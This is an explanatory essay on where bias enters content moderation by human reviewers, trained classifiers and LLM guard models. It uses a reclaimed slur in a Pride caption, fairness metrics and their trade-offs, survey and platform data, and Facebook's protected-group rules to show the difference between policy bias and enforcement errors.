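# Where bias enters content moderation by people, trained classifiers and large language models

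## How people, trained classifiers and language models decide what to remove

Content moderation means deciding, under a platform's rules, whether a user's post stays up, stays up with restrictions or comes down. Wisniak notes in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) that the European Union's Digital Services Act also counts demoting a post in the feed, cutting off the income from it and suspending its author's account as moderation. People once did most of this work. Platforms later added classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to score posts for a category such as hate speech. More recently, platforms have begun to use large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, including a moderation policy.

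People, trained classifiers and language models all make two kinds of mistake. Over-moderation means removing or flagging posts that do not break the rules (false positives), and under-moderation means leaving up posts that do (false negatives). Moderation is biased when these mistakes affect some communities more than others, and finding where the bias starts requires some understanding of how each system makes decisions.

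A gay man might post a photo from a Pride march with the caption "I would die for every one of these f—s", with the slur spelled out. This is a common use of a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use to express pride or belonging. The same caption would be abuse if a stranger wrote it to sneer at the marchers, so the words alone are not enough to tell which it is. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, chose reclaimed slurs for an audit of automated moderation for much the same reason.

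### Human review

Platform staff first write a rule, which might ban slurs that attack people for their sexual orientation but let people use those words about themselves. A person or a program then has to bring a post to a reviewer. In Facebook's early years, another user always did this. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), people reported posts they thought inappropriate, and the company's teams reviewed the reports and removed individual items that broke the rules.

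Most detection is now automated. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), in most categories of violation, more than 90% of the content the company acted on was found by its software before any user reported it. That percentage covers only content Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure how much the software missed or how many harmless posts it flagged.

The Pride post could reach a reviewer because a follower reports it as offensive or because software detects the slur. It then joins a queue. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes how automation sends each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, and ranks items so that possible offline harm and fast-spreading violations come first. A caption with forty likes would presumably wait behind posts about terrorism or suicide. A person might never review it, since Meta's technology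 also settles some user reports automatically.

If a reviewer opens the Pride post, they compare it with the rule and decide whether to remove it. The reviewer may well work for an outside contractor, since Meta has paid firms such as Accenture to supply moderators, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports. When reviewers remove a post, they also mark which policy it broke, and Meta uses those marks to train its models. A reviewer's reading of the Pride post can therefore affect the models even after the post is removed.

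### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a team collects posts and gives them to annotators, the people (or sometimes language models) who label examples for training or testing. Several annotators may label the same post, and the team then has to merge their answers. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores come close to the labels. The model can then score unlabelled posts.

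The model is trained on posts and labels, not on the rule itself. Wisniak points out that most machine-learning moderation learns this way, from the results of people applying a policy, and that this extra step introduces inconsistencies. What happens to the Pride post therefore depends on which posts in the training set resembled it. If the slur appeared there almost only in abuse, the word alone may be enough to raise the score.

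The platform turns a classifier's score into a decision by setting a threshold *t* and treating a post as a violation when its score *s* is higher (*s* > *t*). If the classifier gives the Pride post 0.6, the platform treats it as a violation with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. Raising the threshold reduces the number of posts wrongly treated as violations, but the platform misses more real violations.

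Companies change their confidence thresholds for policy reasons. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user's report before acting.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate enforcement system that uses the prediction and can delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. It also describes a simpler tool that matches new posts against known violations, and gives an example of where that tool struggles. A screenshot of a false health headline should match the original even if a computer's menu bar appears across the top, but an almost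 identical version with two words changed to make the headline true should stay up.

The best-known classifier open to outsiders is Perspective API, which a team at Google released in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores for qualities such as toxicity. By 2021 Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Users choose their own score thresholds. Chance and Chang, who used Perspective as their older point of comparison, set the threshold for its "identity attack" score at 0.7.

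### Large language models and guard models

Most of an LLM's training happens before a platform starts using it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Wisniak describes any grasp of language it acquires as a by-product of this process, and the same is true of anything it learns about how people use a slur. The collection may include insults, Pride speeches and linguistics papers in proportions that no moderator chose.

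Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. Much of this training uses preference data, which are records of which of two answers people or other models judged better. Developers use these data to build a reward model that scores answers during later training. Safety training teaches the model to refuse or avoid content that its developers judge harmful. The developer is often a different company from the platform. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own Muse Spark (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026, drawing on Financial Times reporting).

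The platform adds its own rules last, in a policy prompt, which is a moderation policy written in ordinary language that the model receives with each post. The model then outputs a verdict, and a reason if the prompt asks for one. That reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the verdict. The platform can change a rule by editing the prompt, without collecting and labeling thousands of new posts. OpenAI has claimed that this cuts the time for a policy change from months to hours.

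The decision on the Pride post depends heavily on what the prompt leaves out. No written policy covers every case, and Chance and Chang stress that the model has to resolve any remaining ambiguity when it judges a post. If the prompt bans anti-gay slurs but doesn't mention reclaimed ones, the model still returns an answer, and it can only fill the gap from its earlier training.

General LLMs such as GPT-4o can do this job among many others. A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned specifically to judge whether text breaks a set of safety rules. The difference sounds minor, but it affects what a platform can ask and what it gets back, as three of the systems in Chance and Chang's audit illustrate:

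- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, for unsafe text, one of 14 hazard categories. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use within a group does not meet that definition, so a faithful reading would leave the Pride post alone.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a policy in words and returns a probability that the text violates it, which it computes from the relative weight the model puts on "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Somebody still has to pick a threshold, and Chance and Chang used 0.5. The hate policy forbids racial slurs and allows positive references to a protected group, which leaves a reclaimed racial slur on both sides of the line.
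- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers yes or no on whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. It gives no category. Its makers designed it mainly for conversations between people and chatbots, and a caption under a photo is neither a request nor a reply.

These outputs take different forms, so anyone comparing the systems has to convert them to a common one. Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, though the model might have flagged the post for something else, such as sexual content. That is a reasonable simplification, but some of the measured error could come from the conversion.

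### How platforms combine them in late 2026

No large platform relies on people, trained classifiers or LLMs alone. Simple tools are cheap and already work well on spam, so in the system Wisniak describes, they handle the easy cases and pass the harder ones to an LLM. By February 2024, Meta was also using LLMs to take posts out of human review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. Reviewers' decisions train Meta's classifiers, and the LLMs that heise online describes learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

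The balance between human and automated moderation is shifting quickly. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. In August 2025, the company had announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

In March 2026, Meta announced the largest change, a plan to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law reported that these tools are built on LLMs. According to Meta, they reach the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures are hard to compare because one is a share of people and the other is a count of languages, and neither measures the systems' accuracy in any language.

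Under this plan, people still write the policies, train and test the systems, and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new system takes over only after it consistently beats current methods in tests, which include a comparison with the most experienced reviewers. In early results, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The published examples cover solicitation, scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, but not hate speech, the category the Pride post would fall under.

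Heise online reports that LLMs have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks on certain types of content by the end of 2026. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relates that employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams" and AI systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average performance can improve while performance on one language or one kind of post gets worse.

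Meta publishes a general measure of over-moderation called enforcement precision, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines as correct removals as a percentage of all removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. These global averages do not show whose posts were removed. The same report credits LLMs with a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, Meta's measure of how common violating content is, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had said that the next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence, so AI may have helped both to remove the nudity and to count what was left.

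Perspective API's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with migration, so smaller sites have to find their own replacement. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply recommends an LLM-based triage feature that each community can adapt to its needs. A forum owner answers that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community and that Perspective was their only toxicity tool, and is advised to try a newer Gemini model.

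Outside scrutiny of the new systems has only just begun. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its hardest content decisions, welcomed the March plan with reservations. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results. On 1 October 2026 the Board opened an inquiry, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It has invited public comments on how LLM moderation compares with classifiers and human review, when a case should go to a person, how to prevent bias, and how to audit such systems. The resulting guidance is for the whole industry. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's LLM system, so outsiders won't learn what it found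 until the report comes out.

In all three systems, people make choices at several points before a post like the one from the Pride march stays up or comes down.

| Stage | Human review | Trained classifier | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Platform staff write the policy | Staff write the policy or instructions that annotators apply | Staff write the policy prompt; a guard model may come with its own categories |
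| Preparing whoever or whatever decides | The platform or its vendor hires and trains reviewers | A team collects posts, chooses annotators, merges their labels and designs the model | Developers choose the pretraining text, preference data and safety training |
| Selecting posts | Users report posts, software flags them, and a ranking orders the queue | The platform decides which posts to score | The platform decides which posts to send to the model |
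| Reaching a verdict | A reviewer applies the rule | The platform sets a threshold for the score | The model interprets the prompt; if it returns a score, the platform sets a threshold |
| Acting on it | The platform removes, restricts or keeps the post, and decides who hears an appeal | The platform deletes or demotes the post, or sends it to a reviewer | The platform acts on the verdict or passes the post to a person |

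## What counts as bias: unequal treatment, unequal errors and disagreement

People use the word "bias" for at least four findings about moderation. A platform may remove a larger share of one group's posts than of another's. It may make more mistakes about one group than another. It may change its verdict on a sentence when the only change is the identity term, a word that names a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Or the people judging a post may disagree about whether it breaks the rule. A system can show one of these without the others, so evidence for one doesn't establish another.

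Bias can involve groups that discrimination law does not protect. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) gives the example of a firm that does not want its classifier to flag liberal comments more often than conservative ones.

### Removal rates and error rates

The simplest measure is the removal rate, the share of a group's posts that the platform removes. Calculating it doesn't require deciding whether any removal was right.

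Error rates need that decision for every post. Write TP for violations the platform removes, FP for harmless posts it removes, TN for harmless posts it leaves up and FN for violations it leaves up. Then:

- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that come down.
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of violations that stay up.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removals that were right. Meta reports this figure as enforcement precision.

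The false positive rate is the number of harmless posts removed divided by all harmless posts. It is easy to confuse with the share of removals that were wrong, which divides the same number by all removals.

Each demand has several names in the literature. In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) call their two criteria independence and separation. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) traces independence to demographic parity, which here means equal removal rates, and separation to equalized odds, which means equal false positive and false negative rates.

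Suppose groups A and B each publish 2,000 posts. In group A, 200 posts break the rules, and in group B, 100 do. The same system moderates both groups. It catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 200 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Violations removed (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Harmless posts removed (5%) | 90 of 1,800 | 95 of 1,900 |
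| Total removals | 250 | 175 |
| Removal rate | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 36% | 54% |

The platform removes group A's posts 43% more often than group B's, but most removals of group B's posts are mistakes, compared with only about a third for group A. Members of both groups could truthfully complain, even though the error rates are identical and a harmless post has the same one-in-twenty chance of being removed whoever wrote it. So even if Meta broke its precision figure down by community, a gap between 64% and 46% would not by itself show that its systems treated anyone worse.

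For the man with the Pride photo, the false positive rate seems the most relevant of these numbers, because it measures the risk to people who followed the rules. Precision is relevant only after a post has been removed.

### Why the measures conflict

The platform in the example could equalise removal rates by restoring 75 of group A's removed posts. It doesn't know which removals were wrong, so if it picked at random, about 48 of the 75 would be real violations. It would then catch 56% of group A's violations and 80% of group B's.

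It could aim for equal precision instead. If it still caught 80 of group B's violations, it would have to cut the number of that group's harmless posts it wrongly removed from 95 to 45. Group B's false positive rate would fall to 2.4% while group A's stayed at 5%, so harmless posts from group A would be about twice as likely to be removed.

This is a matter of arithmetic, and better engineering only helps if it gets rid of nearly all the errors. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group's posts that break the rules. Wrong removals make up FPR × (1 − *p*) of all the group's posts, and right removals make up (1 − FNR) × *p*. The ratio of wrong to right removals must equal (1 − precision) / precision. Rearranging gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses:

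FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the false positive rate is 1/9 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have different base rates and a fallible system has the same precision for both, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups.

Chouldechova was writing about criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

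Chouldechova lists three options: letting the groups differ in false negative rate, in false positive rate or in precision. The first can mean missing most of the true cases in one group. In the COMPAS data, matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. In the moderation example, bringing group A's precision down to group B's without changing its 5% false positive rate would mean catching only 76 of its 200 violations. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice, at least in some cases.

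*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the posts scored 0.7 are violations. The average score for harmless posts should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score for violations. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of posts are violations. Coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing software with human moderators would not avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

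### When only the identity term changes

Rates over thousands of posts say little about what a single word does to a verdict. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested this directly by swapping one identity term for another. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They count a classifier as fair in this sense if the score *f* for a sentence *x* stays within a chosen tolerance ε of the score for every swapped version *x′*:

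|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ ε

A change in score does not always change the verdict, since both scores may fall on the same side of the threshold. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) ran tests of this sort on Perspective API and compared scores instead of verdicts, partly because thresholds are likely to vary between uses.

One advantage of the test is that nobody has to label the sentences to measure the gap in scores. But someone still has to decide which swaps should not change the verdict, which can be hard. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should presumably score them differently. Garg and colleagues warn that forcing equal scores on such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group. They concentrate on comments that raters had labelled non-toxic, reasoning that most swaps in a harmless comment leave it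 harmless.

The Pride caption is even less suited to this method. No slur for straight people has the same history, and substituting "straight people" produces a compliment with no slur in it, so a different verdict on that sentence would not prove bias.

Swapping identity terms also changes what a post mentions but not who wrote it. If a classifier mislabels a Black user's post about football because of its dialect, the post may contain no identity term to swap.

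Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can pass this test without having equal error rates, and vice versa. A classifier that blanks out every identity term before scoring will pass every swap, but it may still do badly on one group's posts because of the other words in them. Changing one word can't turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", so the test misses such differences. A classifier may also judge every post in the test data correctly and still fail on swapped sentences that never occur there.

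### From more removals to a charge of bias

Public argument about bias mostly runs on removals. When the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on "censorship" by technology platforms, Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship* predicted hundreds or even thousands of anecdotes, many of them anonymous, that staff would probably be unable to verify. But suppose the counts are solid. The argument then goes like this:

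1. The platform removes a larger share of this group's posts than of other people's.
2. The group's posts break the rules no more often than other people's.
3. So the platform must be removing more of the group's harmless posts, or catching more of its violations.
4. A platform that does either is biased against the group.

The argument fails without its second step, which often goes unstated. Group A in the worked example meets the first condition but not the second, and its error rates are the same as everyone else's. The fourth step also matters. If a platform enforces a rule strictly against one group and laxly against everyone else, that group has a fair complaint even if every removal is correct.

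In the best-known survey on the subject, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a site had taken down any of their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Among trans respondents, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. The figures were 34% for conservatives and 25% for moderates. The difference in content removals between Black and white respondents was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.06), but 16% of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10% of white respondents.

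These numbers only loosely support the first step. They are counts of people rather than posts, and someone who posts fifty times a day has more chances to have something removed. They also exclude any removal that the user accepted as fair.

For the second step, Haimson and colleagues analysed written answers from 207 conservative, trans or Black people who had lost content or accounts. Two researchers compared each description with the site's rules. They found clearly false information among the removed posts of 14 of the 70 conservatives, but only 2 of the 66 trans participants and 3 of the 100 Black participants. Fourteen trans participants and 2 conservatives described content that a site had removed as "adult" even though it followed the guidelines. One of these participants had posted a selfie with a taped chest, which Tumblr allowed. Another had lost videos of cats playing with feathers.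 Eleven of the 100 Black participants described losing posts about racism or racial justice, compared with 1 of the 70 conservatives.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that most removals of the conservatives' posts were correct, while most of the removed posts by trans and Black users followed the rules or fell into a grey area. If so, the argument fails for conservatives, who resemble group A.

The survey gives stronger evidence of bias against trans users than removal counts alone could. If error rates are equal, a group with more removals must also have a smaller share of wrong ones, because both follow from a higher base rate of violating posts. Trans respondents reported more removals than conservatives did, and apparently a larger share of them were mistaken. A single system with equal error rates can't produce both results, although differences in which platforms people use might. The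 inference is weaker for Black respondents because the survey did not clearly establish that they had more content removed.

The researchers coded the removals from what users told them and never saw the removed posts. They disclose that they are all politically liberal. Their three clearest categories of violation (false information, adult content against the rules and hate speech) cover at most 31 of the 70 conservatives, so "mostly correct" is a stronger claim than the counts support. They also treat "Men are trash", which one trans participant had posted about their own sexual assault, as a grey area because of who holds power over whom. Whether a rule should take power into account is a dispute about the rule itself.

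Others have cited the survey for more than it can support. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) calls it, along with work by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, "clear evidence" that over-removals disproportionately harm groups such as sex workers and Black people. The survey didn't ask participants whether they were sex workers, which Haimson and colleagues list as a limitation.

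*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of Twitter suspensions that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. The study tests the second step with observed behaviour instead of recollection. It sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them pro-Trump and half pro-Biden. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. Before the election, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group.

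So the second step is doubtful here, and the gap in suspensions can't establish bias. Mosleh acknowledges that it can't rule bias out either. A link to an unreliable site doesn't necessarily violate the rules, and the study did not measure how many suspensions were mistakes. Twitter could have been too harsh on Trump supporters and still produced these figures. The researchers add that their point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

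Jiang and colleagues compared moderation of YouTube comments under left-leaning and right-leaning videos. After they adjusted for factors such as hate speech and extremeness, comments under both kinds of video were equally likely to be moderated. This adjusted comparison is closer to a test of equal treatment than a raw count is, provided one accepts those factors as legitimate grounds for removal.

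### Who counted the violations?

The arithmetic so far depends on people's decisions about which posts were violations. If the rule is slanted, or the people applying it misread one group's posts, the base rate already contains the bias that the audit was meant to find.

In the worked example, suppose 100 of group A's 200 "violations" were really harmless posts, perhaps reclaimed slurs that annotators took for abuse, and the system removed 80% of them, the same share as of the real violations. The system would then have removed 170 of group A's 1,900 harmless posts, or 8.9%, compared with 5% for group B. An audit that relies on the original labels will still report 5% for both groups.

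Chouldechova raises the same problem about crime data. The records include only reoffenders who were caught, so if the police are more likely to catch those from one group, a fairness test on the records may mislead. In moderation there may be no correct label even in principle, because whether a caption is hateful can depend on who reads it.

Disagreement among annotators may reveal bias that error rates miss. Suppose five annotators read the Pride caption under the same rule and three call it hate speech. A majority vote makes it a violation, so an auditor will count its removal as correct. If the two who disagreed are the only gay annotators, the error rates won't show this. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean bias, since a vague rule can split people at random, but a split along group lines deserves a closer look.

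Researchers have tried to answer the objection in the dispute over political bias by using different judges. In the Twitter study, eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites, and so did groups of ordinary people balanced by party. Both sets of ratings gave the same fourfold gap.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses data from Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach corrections to posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of the 19,569 English-language notes that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, or 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, more came from Democrats, so the difference was not simply due to Republicans posting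 more.

Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in that period, but only 13 met the requirement for cross-party agreement. Without that requirement, the Republican share of notes was 60%, so requiring agreement widened the gap. If Democratic note-writers were producing the gap, one would expect the requirement to narrow it.

This seems a good answer to the charge that liberal fact-checkers invented the difference. But it concerns misleading claims, not hate speech or nudity, and it works because the judges include many members of both parties. Smaller groups don't have that protection. Haimson and colleagues note that trans people make up less than 1% of the US population, so a jury of ordinary users would probably include none. A panel balanced by party could still unanimously misread the Pride caption.

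Many researchers who build hate speech detectors do not address these disputes. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% gave information about computing costs. The share that reported any fairness testing roughly doubled after 2022.

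## Bias written into the rules

Policy bias is unequal treatment of a community that remains even when reviewers or software apply a moderation rule without error. Faulty enforcement is unequal treatment that would disappear if they applied the rule correctly. Better training or a better model helps only with faulty enforcement. Auditors can't detect policy bias from error rates either, because they count errors against the rule itself.

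### Facebook's protected groups

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) described internal documents that ProPublica had obtained. One slide used to train reviewers included a question about which of three groups the rules protected (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

Facebook deleted slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack only if they targeted people by a protected trait. Race, sex, religious affiliation and sexual orientation were protected, but age and occupation were not. If an attack targeted people by two traits, both had to be protected. "White men" combines race and sex, so the rule covered it. "Black children" combines race and age, which made it a "subset" that users could attack more freely. According to a person familiar with the decision, subsets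 such as "female drivers" had not seemed especially sensitive, and Facebook's default was to allow speech.

Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims: "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them." Facebook left the post up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote "All white people are racist", and Facebook removed the post and disabled her account for seven days. Both decisions followed Facebook's rules, because Higgins had targeted only a subset of Muslims, those he called "radicalized", while Delgado had written about a whole race.

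The slide is weaker evidence of racial bias than it looks, because it varies race, sex and age together. The same rule protected black men and left white children unprotected, so its wording treated races identically. The unequal effect came from how people write about different groups. Someone hostile to Muslims can easily add "radicalized", but someone describing racism often needs to talk about white people in general.

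Other removals were mistakes. Leslie Mac, who runs a service that raises money for Black activism, lost access to Facebook after writing "White folks. When racism happens in public — YOUR SILENCE IS VIOLENCE." Angwin and Grassegger saw no rule that the post broke, and Facebook apologised after TechCrunch covered the case.

In a follow-up, *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, ProPublica asked the company to explain its handling of 49 posts that readers thought it had judged wrongly. Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 rulings. In the other eight cases, its reviewers had never ruled on the post or it lacked the information to respond. The defended rulings included removing "Men really are trash" and leaving up a photo that mocked a Black man with stereotypes about food stamps and fried chicken. Readers picked these cases because they were angry about them, so the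 numbers don't give an error rate. But by Facebook's account, 19 of the 41 rulings it could explain would have stood even if its rules had been enforced perfectly.

Facebook added age to its list after the first article. The current policy, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, protects age when an attack also mentions another protected trait, and gives occupation some protection on the same condition. The policy keeps part of the subset idea, because its ban on the most severe attacks still exempts attacks on groups "representing less than half of a group".

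The current text also explicitly treats groups unequally. It bans insults that allege mental illness on the basis of a protected trait, but allows them when the trait is gender or sexual orientation. A reviewer who applied the rule without error would remove "Catholics are mentally ill" and leave up "gay people are mentally ill". Meta justifies the exception by citing political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people, and the casual use of words like "weird". In its *Multiple Case Decision* on posts about transgender people, the Oversight Board warns that the policy revisions of January 2025 may harm LGBTQIA+ people, and criticizes Meta for not saying what human rights checks, if any, it did beforehand.

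### Should the rules treat every group alike?

Facebook's main argument for neutral rules was consistency across the world. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, told ProPublica that Facebook's users had "very different ideas about what is OK to share". Neutral rules are also easier to apply. The same religious group may dominate one country and face persecution in another. A reviewer with a few seconds per post can check a list of traits, but can't easily work out which group holds power in a country they have never visited.

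The law professor Danielle Citron objected that colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it". Facebook's internal figures gave this some support. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes a chart from the protests after George Floyd's murder, in which the three derogatory terms that Facebook's software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". A later Washington Post report cites an internal document from April 2020, which said that about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men. The period this figure covers is unclear.

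Neutral rules were only part of the cause. The software was better at finding common insults such as "men are pigs" than rarer and more vicious ones. Facebook had also stopped it from automatically deleting many slurs, because the software couldn't easily recognise when members of a community were using them in a friendly way. That restriction presumably spared some posts like the Pride caption but also left up more abuse.

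The argument for weighing a group's vulnerability is that similar words harm some groups more than others. Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Almost all of the ten they rated worst attacked minorities, and five attacked Black people. White conservatives whom the researchers visited in Southern states broadly agreed. The team then proposed limiting automatic deletion to direct threats against anyone and attacks on Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQIA people and people of mixed race.

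Executives rejected most of this in February 2020. They objected that the plan would end automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans, among others. A document prepared for them also raised how "conservative partners" might react. Whatever the motives, the first objection is a good one, because any list of favoured groups will leave out some people who can fairly complain. It is a weaker objection to weighing severity in general. Users had rated individual posts, and Facebook could have used those ratings without turning them into a list of five groups.

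The executives did approve one change. In late 2020, Facebook's software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 a day. The company still classed these comments as hate speech, and users could still report them. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed an approach that "takes power and historical dynamics into account". Facebook was now deliberately enforcing a neutral rule unequally, and the text of the rule did not disclose this.

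### From rulebook to prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Spotify, compares how rules reach the people or systems that apply them. For human review, a company turns its policy into guidelines, which annotators and moderators test on invented examples and edge cases. They report what they find unclear, and a reviewer puzzled by a reclaimed slur can at least ask someone.

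For a trained classifier, the guidelines become the label definitions that annotators apply. Collecting many labels averages out individual mistakes but not a bias in the definition, because careful annotators will all reproduce it. Labels that followed the 2017 rules would have taught a classifier that attacks on "black children" were acceptable. Adding age to the policy would not have changed those labels. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical, so a classifier may keep enforcing a rule the company has dropped.

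With a policy prompt, the company would only have to add "age" to the text. But the model's verdicts also depend on the policy's wording and layout, not only its meaning. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy and had it sort playlist requests from a music platform, using a dataset of 2,115 texts built with the platform's moderators. Versions with headings and bullet points did best, and wordy ones did worst. A version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% accuracy over five runs and a shortened one 78.97%, a difference well within chance, but the two versions still led to different verdicts on some requests.

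A company that looked only at accuracy would treat those two prompts as interchangeable, even if the changed verdicts fell mostly on one community. Palla and colleagues recommend testing for such uneven effects but didn't do so themselves.

Their result also makes it harder to say what applying a rule "without error" means. If two fair paraphrases of a policy produce opposite verdicts on a post, the cause could be the wording, the model or the way they interact. Palla and colleagues suggest logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it. Another check would be to run the same posts through several paraphrases and models. If a verdict is unfair across all of them, the rule is probably the cause.

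### The exception for reclaimed slurs

Meta's policy allows slurs that people use "self-referentially or in an empowering way", but Meta may remove the post if the speaker's intention is unclear. The written rule therefore protects the man with the Pride photo only if he makes his intention clear.

According to an Oversight Board decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights cases, this condition exists because people who come across a slur without clues that it is friendly may feel intimidated and say less themselves. That harm is real, but the condition gives people who use reclaimed words a burden that other users never face, and a reviewer who makes no errors could still remove an ambiguous but harmless caption. This is policy bias by the definition above, though it may be justified.

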